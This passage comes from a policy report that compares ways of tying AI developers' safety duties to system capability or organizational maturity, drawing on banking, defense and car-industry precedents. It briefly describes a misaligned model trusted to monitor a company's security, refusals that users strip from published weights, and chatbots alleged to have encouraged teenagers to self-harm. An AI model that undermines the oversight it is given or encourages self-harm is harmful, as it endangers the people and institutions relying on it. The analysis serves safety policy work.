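The ranking of the two basic designs can also reverse. Let *d* be the share of safeguards that maturity-scaled duties demand, *c* the share the firm can deliver, and *p* the chance that somebody notices the danger. Maturity-scaled duties leave 100 × (1 − *dc*). Capability-triggered duties without a stop rule leave 100 × (1 − *pc*), so they do better only if *p* is greater than *d*. With the numbers above, this requires somebody to notice the danger more than 30% of the time. If somebody noticed it only 20% of the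 time, capability-triggered duties would leave 94 and maturity-scaled duties would leave 91.

With a stop rule, capability-triggered duties leave 100 × (1 − *p*), and they do better whenever *p* exceeds *dc*, which is 9%. So with a stop rule, the capability trigger is the better choice even if the firm notices the danger only one time in ten.

A very good short list of basic safeguards could change this result. If those safeguards provided 70% of the full protection and were simple enough for the firm to deliver 80% of them, maturity-scaled duties would leave 44, compared with 50 under a stop rule with self-testing. A stop rule with outside testing would still do far better. These assumptions seem optimistic for a system like Astra, since even OpenAI could not train it to resist every jailbreak.

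Maturity-scaled duties work best when an organization is mature. If it must carry out the full set of duties and delivers 90% of it, 10 units remain, whether or not anybody has tested the system. If somebody noticed the danger 90% of the time and the organization did only what the rules required, capability-triggered duties would leave 19. But this reversal happens where the public was already in the least danger.

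The example counts only harm, but holding a system back also means losing its benefits, and testers will sometimes stop a harmless system. If the benefits of release outweighed the 100 units of harm, stopping the system would be a mistake. This is a good reason to reserve stop rules for severe dangers and to let the developer proceed as soon as its safeguards work.

### Shared blind spots and ignored stop rules

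The low figures at the bottom of the table depend on outsiders catching what the firm misses. If the firm notices half of the dangerous systems, outside testers have to catch 80% of the rest to bring the total to 90%. If the testers ask the same standard questions as the firm, with as little elicitation, they might catch only 20% of the rest. The total would then be 60%, and the harm left would be 40 instead of 10. Inspectors who simply accepted the testers' report would not catch any more.

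An auditor's independence depends partly on money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also recommend standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor. Finally, they want people to look urgently for ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit.

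Outsiders also need permission to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so researchers who find flaws risk bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work.

Testers also need to know what counts as crossing a threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders have trouble verifying whether a model has crossed one. For hacking and biological misuse, the paper proposes deriving common thresholds from expected harm, taking into account how the developer releases the model.

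Inspectors may catch fewer than the assumed 60% of the remaining cases. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, at which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Today's inspectors might find an unguarded model at a disorganized firm, but could easily miss one that a firm was hiding.

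Developers might not obey the stop rule, so the table below varies the share who stop when told to, as well as the share of dangerous systems that somebody notices. It assumes that developers who disobey still apply the safeguards they can deliver.

| Dangerous systems noticed | All developers stop | 90% stop | Half stop | None stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 53.5 | 67.5 | 85 |
| 90% | 10 | 16.3 | 41.5 | 73 |
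| 96% | 4 | 10.7 | 37.6 | 71.2 |

If somebody notices 90% of dangerous systems but only half of developers stop, adding the inspectors saves about 4 units, while getting 90% of developers to stop saves about 25. In that situation, a regulator should spend additional money on enforcement rather than better detection.

Nobody knows how many developers would obey. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026 several leading developers had weakened or voided their own pledges to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work that year, but both had other products to sell in the meantime. The forty-person firm may have only one product, so it would probably pause only under threat of a penalty.

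### Published weights

The timing of a discovery matters much more if the firm plans to publish its model's weights, because it could withdraw a closed model a month after release but could not take back published weights.

In the worked example, outside testing and a stop rule left 10 units of harm because somebody noticed 90% of dangerous systems in time. If half of those discoveries came only after publication, the rule would stop 45% of dangerous systems and leave 55 units.

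Users can also remove a published model's refusals, so the share of protection the firm can deliver may be close to zero. Without a stop rule, both designs would then leave nearly 100.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss open model, shows how testing before publication can work. The developers give outside specialists access to candidate models before deciding whether to release one. The security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland tests the models' hacking ability, a federal cyber-defense center assesses overall risk, and Spiez Lab, part of the country's civil protection office, tests whether the models help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. For dangers that involve malicious users, evaluators test each candidate both as it is and with its refusals removed, since those users could remove them. They test in English, German, French, Italian and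 Serbian, in case the model behaves differently in a less common language.

A small firm could borrow specialists in the same way. For published weights, capability-triggered duties with a stop rule are clearly the better design, provided that outsiders first test the model with its refusals removed. Maturity-scaled duties could be better only if nobody tested the model until after publication and the short list of duties happened to include something useful, such as a waiting period before the weights went online.

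### A developer in another country

A firm in a country with neither kind of law has no duties under either design. Other governments may be able to block its website, but they cannot recall files people have already downloaded.

Capability testing is still useful here because outsiders can often do it without the developer's help. To judge a company's maturity, they would need interviews and internal documents, which a foreign company can refuse to provide. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after the Chinese company released the model and four days before its deadline for publishing the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. But Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run, so they had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The assessment could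 warn network defenders, but it set no conditions for publishing the weights.

Foreign developers also limit what the best domestic rule can achieve. If a fifth of equally dangerous systems come from abroad and each does its full 100 units of harm, a rule that reduces the harm from each domestic system to 4 units still leaves an average of about 23 (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 100). Further improvements at home would then prevent very little harm, and it would make more sense to seek an international agreement or strengthen the systems that people might attack. *Small models, big threats* (2026) recommends investing in such resilience but warns that attack may be much easier than defense. Someone might use AI to design a biological weapon faster than a government could make and distribute a vaccine.

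A strict rule might also drive developers abroad. A lenient rule could then do better by keeping them within reach, but only if the strict rule would drive out most of them. If developers that stay cause 4 units of harm each and those that leave cause 100, average harm per developer reaches the 91 units left by maturity-scaled duties only when about 91% leave. Neither design prevents much harm from developers abroad, but capability testing gives some warning.

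### A careful laboratory with a modest system

The opposite combination is a mature laboratory whose system could do only 2 units of harm. If duties scaled with maturity, the laboratory would have to adopt the full set of safeguards, and delivering 90% of them would leave 0.2 units of harm. It would have to do little if duties depended on capability, so all 2 units would remain.

Maturity-scaled duties therefore leave slightly less harm, but the reduction is small for the effort required. The full set of safeguards prevents 1.8 units of harm here, whereas it would prevent 90 if the system were as dangerous as the forty-person firm's. Capability-triggered duties are the better design in this case because they let the laboratory and its regulator direct their effort to where it prevents fifty times as much harm.

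However, a modest system can be more dangerous than it looks. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that knows nothing dangerous about biology and a much weaker model that does. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but the two together might be. Testers could catch this by testing the models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that relies on a misaligned model to monitor the company's security. This is a harder problem because the danger comes from the model's job and might not show up in a test of its abilities. If a laboratory trusts a modest system with work like this, the ranking reverses and duties that cover the whole organization are better.

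### Character.AI

Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a republished CNN story, reports that two former Google employees launched Character.AI in 2021 and that the company had about 70 staff in 2025. Its chatbots often imitated celebrities and fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued, alleging that the platform was responsible for her 14-year-old son's suicide. Other families alleged that it had given their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. The company settled five cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026, so those cases did not establish whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

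CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October and that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes their allegation that the company marketed the product as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". They said it had more than 20 million monthly users.

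Capability thresholds for catastrophic risks would not have covered these alleged harms. A chatbot can encourage a lonely teenager to self-harm without knowing anything about weapons or hacking. METR's template suggests defining a catastrophic risk as one that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. If one in a million of Character.AI's users suffered serious harm in a month, that would be about 20 people, far too few to meet this definition.

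In the terms of the worked example, a catastrophic-risk threshold has no chance of detecting the problem, so capability-triggered duties would leave 100. Maturity-scaled duties would leave 91 if Character.AI counted as less mature, and less if it counted as more mature. They do better only if the short list includes something relevant, such as age checks or a way to respond when a user mentions suicide. If the list covers only theft of the weights and reports of cyberattacks, the two designs do equally badly.

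Regulators could try to fix the capability trigger by adding a threshold for psychological manipulation, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists among the abilities that testers should assess. But a threshold low enough to cover a friendly, persuasive companion would probably cover almost every popular chatbot. The alleged danger at Character.AI came largely from children's exposure to a product designed to feel like a relationship.

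A trigger based on use would fit this danger better than one based on maturity or capability. It could apply to any company that offers companion chatbots to minors. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules based on use can reach much further than lawmakers intend. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, covered AI systems that affected access to jobs and many services, and might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. A rule limited to companion chatbots for minors would avoid most of that overreach.

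An audit of the whole company might also have found the problem. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover social harms such as addiction to AI and facilitation of self-harm, as well as misuse and theft. But they propose these audits for developers whose systems are within about a year of the best, and a company can run a popular companion service on a much weaker model.

Character.AI eventually blocked users under 18 from back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. This was in effect a stop rule for those users, and a company with about 70 staff was able to carry it out.

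## Rules in other industries that match required maturity to hazard

Required maturity means that an organization must show it is fit to run a dangerous system before it begins. Neither maturity-scaled nor capability-triggered duties require this. Banks, defense contractors and carmakers have all worked with some version of required maturity, with mixed results. The banks' version was voluntary, and the Pentagon suspended the most demanding part of its own before that part had fully taken effect.

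### Matching a bank's defenses to its risks

In June 2015 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), whose members include the main US bank regulators, released a Cybersecurity Assessment Tool, essentially a long questionnaire that a bank's managers filled in themselves. The tool grew out of a pilot at more than 500 institutions, according to Cwalina and Cox, two lawyers who described the launch.

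Under FFIEC (2017), the managers first rate the bank's inherent risk, meaning its risk before any protective measures. They place each activity on one of five levels: Least, Minimal, Moderate, Significant or Most. Many levels have numerical ranges. For example, a bank with 21 to 100 internet connections is at Moderate for that item, and a bank with more than 200 is at Most. When an activity falls between two levels, the managers should choose the higher one. The level that covers most of the activities usually becomes the bank's overall risk profile.

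The managers then rate the bank's maturity in five domains, including oversight and incident response. The lowest level, Baseline, is the minimum that laws and regulators expect. The higher levels are Evolving, Intermediate, Advanced and Innovative. As in the Capability Maturity Model, a bank reaches a level only if it meets every statement at that level and below, although it can use an equivalent protection to meet a statement. It gets a separate level for each domain and no overall score.

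Finally, a chart shows the risk and maturity ratings side by side. The suitable maturity levels rise with the risk, though there is no single correct maturity level for each risk level.

The table shows part of the risk rating for an invented bank, both today and after it has cut back some activities.

| Activity | Today | Risk level | After cutting back | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet connections | 35 | Moderate | 18 | Minimal |
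| Unsecured external connections | 8 | Moderate | None | Least |
| Outside companies with access to internal systems | 8 (120 people) | Moderate | 4 (40 people) | Minimal |
| Network devices | 4,000 | Moderate | 4,000 | Moderate |
| Customers who send person-to-person payments | 3,000 | Moderate | 3,000 | Moderate |
| Payment cards issued through another company | 8,000 | Minimal | 8,000 | Minimal |
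| Cloud providers for critical activities | 2, private cloud only | Minimal | 2, private cloud only | Minimal |

Five of the seven activities are rated Moderate today, so the bank has a Moderate profile. Suppose its managers require at least Evolving maturity in every domain for Moderate risk, and at least Baseline for Minimal risk. The bank is at Evolving in four domains but only at Baseline in oversight, so its oversight is less mature than its risk profile requires.

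FFIEC offers two remedies. The bank can raise its maturity, which here would mean, among other things, having its board review and approve the cybersecurity program at least once a year. Or it can reduce its risk. If it makes the cuts in the table, four of the seven activities will be at Minimal, so its profile will drop to Minimal and its present oversight will be sufficient.

An AI developer would have a similar choice, and the forty-person firm could probably switch to a weaker model much sooner than it could improve its processes.

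However, the tool's way of combining risks would suit AI badly. It usually sets the overall profile at the most common risk level, so a developer with twenty harmless products and one that can break into power companies would be rated low-risk. FFIEC leaves managers to decide whether to give extra weight to a category that seems especially dangerous.

The questionnaire left almost everything to the managers' judgment. Its use was voluntary, and a bank that wanted an independent check could ask its own internal auditors. Regulators had other powers over banks, but a poor result did not by itself restrict what a bank could do.

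FFIEC withdrew the tool on August 31, 2025. FDIC's *Sunset of FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool* (2024), a notice from one of the member regulators, says that the tool's basic security controls were still sound, but that newer resources had appeared and the council had decided not to update the tool to reflect them. *FFIEC CAT Sunset Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), from CSBS, the association of state bank supervisors, calls the tool "inadequate" on its own.

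The regulators kept the idea behind the tool. The Federal Reserve's *FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool Sunset Statement* (2024) tells banks that any replacement should match their risk, and warns that examiners may look into matters that no tool covers. The tool is a good example of how to design such a scheme, but none of these notices gives figures on whether banks that used it suffered fewer break-ins, so it is not evidence that such a scheme works.

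### What a defense contractor must show

The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has more force, because a company that lacks the required level cannot win the contract.

Since 2017, contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information have had to follow security standards from NIST. According to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, the government largely relied on contractors to report their own compliance for eight years. In 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed a small sample of ten research contractors and found all ten in violation.

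The department created CMMC in 2020 to check compliance, and simplified it in 2024. The table is based on GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, and on the Department of War's current program page. (The Defense Department now also uses that name.)

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Security requirements | Assessor under the 2024 rules | Assessor since July 2026 |
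|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm every three years if the information is defense-related; otherwise the contractor | The contractor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical of this information | 134 | The department's own assessors, every three years | Suspended |

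The office that needs the work sets the required maturity level before it invites bids, based on how sensitive the information is and regardless of the bidder's size or experience. According to CSIS, this is because stolen weapons data does just as much damage to national security when a small business loses it. The case for tying AI safety obligations to system capability rests on the same reasoning.

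The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) now measures maturity only indirectly. The first version had five levels and assessed how well a company documented and managed its security processes, as well as whether it met specific security requirements. The 2024 version dropped the process assessment and kept the security requirements. Outside assessors who interview staff and test equipment will learn something about whether a company follows its own rules, but the certificate mainly shows that particular safeguards were in place at the time.

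### Costs, assessors and the suspension

Small businesses make up roughly three-quarters of defense contractors, and their main complaint was cost. The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment at level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessors and the rest for preparation and staff time. That figure assumes the company already meets the 110 requirements. The federal Small Business Administration put the total at up to $594,000.

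CSIS points out that critics often confuse the cost of the assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standards, which contractors had been required to do since 2017. It suggests loans for small contractors, and Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have grants that can pay for compliance work. Regulators should make the same distinction for AI. If a developer says it cannot afford an audit, they should ask whether the audit itself is expensive or whether the developer has yet to build what the auditors would look for.

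Some of the burden came from large contractors, which increasingly required level 2 of small subcontractors that had no need for sensitive information, in case they received some later. An AI rule could have the same side effect if, for example, cloud companies required every customer that trained a model to follow a frontier developer's procedures.

The program also had few assessors. *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, cites the department's estimate that 35% of contractors would need an outside assessment. GAO counted about 200,000 contractors, so about 70,000 would need one. In December 2025, the 92 authorized assessment firms had a total of 633 certified assessors. Once the program was fully running, each firm would have had to complete about 250 assessments a year, or roughly one every working day. GAO warned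 that the department had not worked out how to handle a shortage of assessors, and that frequent waivers could undermine the program.

Outside assessments were due to become a general condition for level 2 contracts on November 10, 2026, but the department suspended them on July 13. Officials blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said the program was driving innovative companies out of defense work (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). A memorandum called CMMC "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026). Contracting officers had to remove outside assessment requirements from existing contracts as well as new ones (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II*, 2026).

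Contractors must still protect the information, assess themselves and affirm every year that they comply. The department also does some assessments itself. A contractor that falsely affirms compliance can be sued under the False Claims Act (FCA).

Officials would not rule out cancelling the program, according to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said more than half of those who responded to a request for comments supported the pause. Arrington (2026), one of Davies's predecessors, disagreed in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, arguing that this was no time to loosen the standard.

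In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes. According to *CMMC Pause*, a summary of the reporting by the security company Hive Systems, the changes included clearer guidance for assessors and possibly a narrower restart of outside assessments. The department had not approved any of them.

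### Did CMMC make contractors more secure?

The program had little time to show results, and the best available evidence is contractors' self-assessments. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors published by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. The average self-assessed score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, out of a possible 110. Over the same year, the share of contractors extremely or very confident in their score's accuracy fell from 89% to 65%.

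The survey took place in May, when contractors still expected outside assessors in November. The prospect of an inspection may have already helped by making them check their own answers more carefully. Alternatively, scores may have risen faster than security. Both explanations favor outside assessment, but CyberSheath would benefit from stricter checks, and a survey cannot measure whether thieves stole less.

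Davies also objected that an assessment shows a company's security at a single moment, while attackers keep changing their methods. This would be a more serious problem for AI developers, who may change a model every few weeks, than for a machine shop that keeps the same network for years. Another of her objections was that CMMC covers data but not the protection of production lines, so a contractor could pass at the required level and still have a factory that hackers could shut down. Catastrophic-risk thresholds would likewise have missed the alleged harms at Character.AI.

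### Why carmakers use two scales

The software in a modern car gets two separate ratings, one for the harm a failure could do and one for the people who write it.

The hazard rating comes from ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of cars' electrical and electronic systems. Before designing a function, engineers list the ways it could fail dangerously and rate each on three scales. Severity goes up to 3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure goes up to 4, for very common driving situations. Controllability goes up to 3, for failures that fewer than 90% of drivers could handle. The standard uses a table to convert these ratings into an integrity level, and the result is the same as adding them. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

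Suppose that a power-steering motor could suddenly turn the wheel at highway speed. Engineers might rate this 3 for severity, 4 for exposure and 3 for controllability, for a total of 10, which is level D. Like the bank, they could reduce the risk. If they chose a weaker motor that at least 99% of drivers could easily overpower, controllability would drop to 1, the total to 8, and the level to B.

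The level determines how thoroughly engineers have to work. For software at level A, the standard strongly recommends tests that run every statement in the code. At level D, it strongly recommends tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which takes far more effort. The people who assess a level D function's safety must also be independent of the department that developed it, including in management and release authority.

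To assess a supplier's organization, many carmakers use Automotive SPICE, a maturity model from the same family as the software models of the 1990s. Appraisers rate each of the supplier's processes from level 0 to level 5. At level 1 the process achieves its purpose, at level 2 the supplier also plans and monitors it, and at level 3 it follows an organization-wide standard. Carmakers commonly ask their software suppliers for level 2 or 3.

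Merging the two scales would lose information a carmaker needs. A supplier may write software for both the steering and the interior lights. Its processes could be equally mature in both projects, but only a fault in the steering software can kill someone. A single combined rating would be too strict for the lights or too lenient for the steering.

A good rating on one scale doesn't guarantee a good rating on the other, either. A supplier could follow well-run processes and still build a steering system without a backup sensor because nobody had asked what would happen if the first sensor failed, and Automotive SPICE appraisers would not necessarily object. Conversely, a few outstanding engineers at an immature company can build one very safe steering system.

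ISO 26262 calls for companies to have a quality management system and a culture that supports safety. It also calls for customers choosing a supplier to consider whether the supplier can develop products of comparable complexity and integrity level. But it doesn't match integrity levels to maturity levels, for example by requiring Automotive SPICE level 3 for integrity level D, so carmakers have to decide how much maturity is enough.

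Industrial security has a similar arrangement for attacks rather than accidents. The IEC 62443 standards cover the control systems that run power stations, chemical plants and other industrial sites. They define four security levels by the attacker a system should resist, an approach RAND also uses in its levels for protecting model weights. They also define four maturity levels for the supplier's development process. A very mature supplier may sell a simple controller that keeps out only casual intruders. That may be fine for a parking garage but unacceptable for a chemical reactor, so the owner sets a target security level for each part of the site and checks whether the installed equipment meets it.

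Averaging the two scales would be misleading for AI too, because the forty-person firm would score much the same as a careful laboratory with a modest system.

### What these schemes rely on

Matching required maturity to hazard works best when people know the hazard before work begins, an independent party checks the organization, and a buyer or regulator can reject it. The schemes meet these conditions to different degrees.

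| | Hazard known in advance | Independent assessors | Someone able to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank assessment tool | Yes, from the bank's own activities | Optional | Not through the tool itself |
| CMMC since July 2026 | Yes, the buyer knows what information it will share | Only for selected government checks | Yes, the Defense Department |
| Car software | Mostly, from an analysis of each function | Yes, for the most hazardous functions and often for suppliers' processes | Yes, the carmaker |
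| Frontier AI | Only partly | Few, and mostly at the developer's invitation | Rarely before release |

Frontier AI differs most from the other cases on the first condition, that the hazard is known before work begins. The Pentagon knows that a contract involves missile drawings before anyone bids, and engineers know what a steering motor can do before anyone writes its software. An AI developer may discover a dangerous ability only after training, when it has already built the system that required greater maturity.

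A regulator would therefore have to set the required maturity from a forecast. Forecasts are easier to make for developers who follow than for those who lead. Before OpenAI tested Astra, nobody could be sure which model would first meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking. Anyone who now sets out to match Astra should expect a dangerous system and can prepare for one. The hardest case to forecast is a developer like the forty-person firm, whose method was unexpectedly cheap.

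AI would need fewer assessors than defense contracting because there are far fewer frontier developers than defense contractors, but it lacks agreed assessment methods. A CMMC assessor has a list of 110 requirements, and an Automotive SPICE appraiser has a rating scale that carmakers and suppliers both understand. AI maturity models differ in what they measure, so training more auditors would not be enough.

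Frontier AI developers are hard to refuse because they have no single buyer. A carmaker can reject a steering supplier and choose another, which keeps the first supplier's software out of that car. An AI developer that loses a government contract can still sell to millions of other customers, and one that publishes its weights needs no customers. Refusing a developer would probably require a law that makes developers get permission before training or release.

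Even then, the authority would have to be willing to use it. The Defense Department could refuse any contractor, but it suspended outside assessments because it wanted more suppliers quickly. A government anxious to keep its AI companies ahead of a rival country's would be under similar pressure, and would find it hardest to turn away the developers with the most capable systems.

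## Hybrid proposals for AI

Several proposals combine a test of the system with a check on the organization. They differ in which comes first and who carries it out, and the forty-person firm would fare very differently under each.

### Light duties until a model fails a cheap test

Under METR's template for developers behind the frontier, a developer has light duties only while all its models score below its limits on a list of easy-to-run tests. The table lists some of these tests with the scores METR offers for comparison.

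| Subject | Test | Scores for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU | GPT-4o 85.7%, o1 91.8% |
| Mathematics | MATH | GPT-4o 76.6%, Grok 2 76.1% |
| Programming | HumanEval | GPT-4o 91.0% |
| Laboratory methods | ProtocolQA | Human experts 79%, o1-preview 73.1%, GPT-4o 57.4% |
| Finding security flaws | eyeballvul | Claude 3 Opus 14.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.1% |
| AI research | LiveCodeBench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% |

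The developer sets its own limits, which should be well below these scores for the dangerous subjects. It publishes its results with each release. It estimates how much training compute would take a model past a limit, so that it has time to prepare.

Under METR's rule, one score over a limit triggers the full measures, however low the others are. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini scored only 7.6% on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, against 39% for GPT-4o, yet it could beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. A rule that averaged the scores might have left it under the light duties, but under METR's rule its programming score alone would probably have ended them.

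The full measures start with a much harder assessment. The developer identifies tasks a model would have to be able to do before it could cause severe harm, then has to show that its own model can't do them. Its testers must try as hard as a criminal with the weights would, for instance by retraining the model to attempt harmful tasks or running several copies together. An internal committee and an outside organization then decide which dangerous abilities the developer has ruled out.

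The developer repeats the assessment at least every six months, and whenever it trains a model with four times the effective compute of the last one assessed. If the forty-person firm used 50% more computing with methods three times as efficient, effective compute would rise 4.5-fold and the firm would have to repeat the assessment, even though the new model was far below California's compute threshold.

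The developer may not deploy a model until it has confirmed that its security matches what the model can do. If it can't confirm this within four weeks of starting the assessment, it must halt further frontier development until it can. This deadline is a backstop, since the developer is supposed to have the security in place before it builds a model that needs it. However, somebody could still steal a dangerous model from a poorly secured computer during those four weeks.

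Under this policy the forty-person firm would begin with light duties, much as it would if duties scaled with maturity. Those light duties might well end after a standard test of the system's ability to find security flaws, even if nobody at the firm had thought about hacking. The firm could not carry out the harder assessment alone, so without a partner it could not rule out a dangerous ability. It would then have to apply the safeguards for that ability or stop.

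The safeguards for hacking are the weakest part of the template. If a model could help a beginner make a chemical or biological weapon, the developer must protect the weights against most criminal gangs and insiders, and its filters must be robust before any public release. If a model is very good at hacking, the developer must study whether it could cause catastrophic damage out of proportion to its benefits for defenders. If so, the developer should "consider" requirements for security, safeguards or access. The forty-person firm could do both and still release its system without adopting any of those requirements. METR warns that these full measures may not be adequate for the most advanced laboratories and suggests making them much more detailed. A regulator who used the template would at least have to change "consider" to "adopt".

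### Replacing the 2024 scores

All the models in the table date from 2024, and almost any new general-purpose model now beats them. A developer that set its limits below GPT-4o's scores today would immediately fail the first screen, as would the maker of a booking assistant built on a recent published model. Nearly everyone would be subject to the full measures, which defeats the purpose of a low-effort first screen.

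Raising the limits as the frontier advances would be a reasonable fix for general knowledge and mathematics, where a high score is only a sign that a model may be near the frontier. It would be a mistake for the dangerous subjects. If the light duties covered any model a year behind the best, then from September 2027 they would cover a model as good at hacking as Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in September 2026. The existence of better models would not make that model less able to break into a hospital network, although the hospital might have better defenses by then.

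Human scores go out of date more slowly. Experts' 79% on ProtocolQA means much the same in 2026 as it did in 2024, so a limit tied to expert performance can stay the same. The test itself may still become unreliable if its questions and answers end up in training data. OpenAI wrote a new test of its own for Astra, which a small developer could hardly do.

The 2024 list doesn't seem to have an agreed successor. METR (2025) has published another example framework, last updated that November, which draws mainly on the EU's code of practice and secondarily on METR's earlier work and California's SB 53. METR says it considers this version neither state of the art nor what it would recommend if the law did not require such a document.

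Government institutes are probably the best source of new reference scores, because they already test recent models with methods that most developers lack. A small developer could compare its model with a published one that an institute had tested. But institutes would need to replace the scores often, because open models follow closed ones so closely in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests that a year-old list could badly mislead anyone who used it to judge what was ordinary.

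### One capable model, duties for the whole company

Most duties in METR's template concern particular models. Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch a variant of their proposal in which a single model brings the whole company under the rules. The law might, for example, cover any developer that has trained at least one model with 10²⁶ FLOP or with at least $100 million of compute. The duties could then extend to the company's governance, its protection against disloyal employees and its other models. They do not develop the idea further, but call it "well worth considering", perhaps as a step toward a trigger based on the company itself.

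They also leave the content of the duties open and describe a wide range of options. Under the lightest, a company would only disclose its riskiest activities. Under a middle option, it might appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and bring in independent auditors before its most dangerous decisions. The strictest would resemble the regulation of nuclear power, with a licence for each site, continuous inspections, security clearances and compulsory training for operators.

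When a hybrid proposal requires a developer to adopt company-wide practices after training a dangerous system, it becomes a form of required maturity. This has an advantage over regulating one model at a time, because a company's habits affect every model it builds. A developer that had to vet its staff after training one dangerous system would already have vetted staff when it trained the next.

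With a compute trigger, this design would not cover the forty-person firm, whose model took only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. With a capability threshold instead, the firm would face the company-wide duties as soon as someone found out what its system could do. It could appoint a risk officer within a week, but it would need much longer to become an organization in which people listen to that officer, so the law would also have to keep the system out of use in the meantime.

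A wording such as "has trained at least one model" raises another difficulty, because it never stops being true. A firm could delete its dangerous system, return to harmless products and still be covered ten years later. It would make more sense to release a developer from the regime once it had destroyed the model or handed it to somebody better able to guard it. The bank in the FFIEC example had a similar choice, since it could cut back its activities instead of improving its oversight. This exit would not be appropriate for a developer that had already published the weights.

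### Registering developers and approving models

A government can't apply any of these rules to a developer it doesn't know about. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues for a national register of the most advanced models, which she first proposed with two colleagues in 2023. Workers, doctors, cars and pesticides all have registers of some kind, but the United States has none specifically for AI.

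To register a model, a developer would tell the government how much compute and data it used, where the data came from, what tests it ran, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. The information would stay confidential. The developer would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard, so Hadfield expects the work to be manageable for small companies as well as large ones. She adds that registration would require a company to know what it was building, which is a modest form of maturity.

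Commercial buyers would help with enforcement. A business would have to check that a model was registered before paying for it, just as an employer has to check that a new worker may legally work in the country, so a foreign developer would need to register if it wanted customers. If officials learned of a serious danger, they could suspend a model's registration, and buyers would have to stop using it. Software might check the registration every time a customer sent the model a request.

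The 2023 proposal by Hadfield and her colleagues set the threshold just beyond the largest model then available. They wanted to mark the point where governments could no longer see what was going on, and didn't claim that danger began there. A threshold based on model size could miss a forty-person firm. If it did include the firm, the firm would have to report what tests it had run and could truthfully answer "none", which would still help an official decide where to send testers. Suspending a model's registration would work much less well once its weights were public, because a criminal who had downloaded them could ignore the suspension.

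Some proposals in Congress would go further and let the government block dangerous models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three major ones had appeared by early December, and each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act includes the power to block but sets no binding federal safety standards, so developers might not know what would satisfy the regulator. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities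 grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

If the forty-person firm's system counted as advanced under the MONITOR Act, the firm could not release it based only on its own weak tests. Requiring approval before release would do less to prevent theft during training or harm from a model that the firm used only internally. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would be better placed to notice those dangers, but the government would have to know about the firm to station evaluators there.

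None of the three is law. Democrats retake Congress next year, and the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that they think AI's rapid growth demands action.

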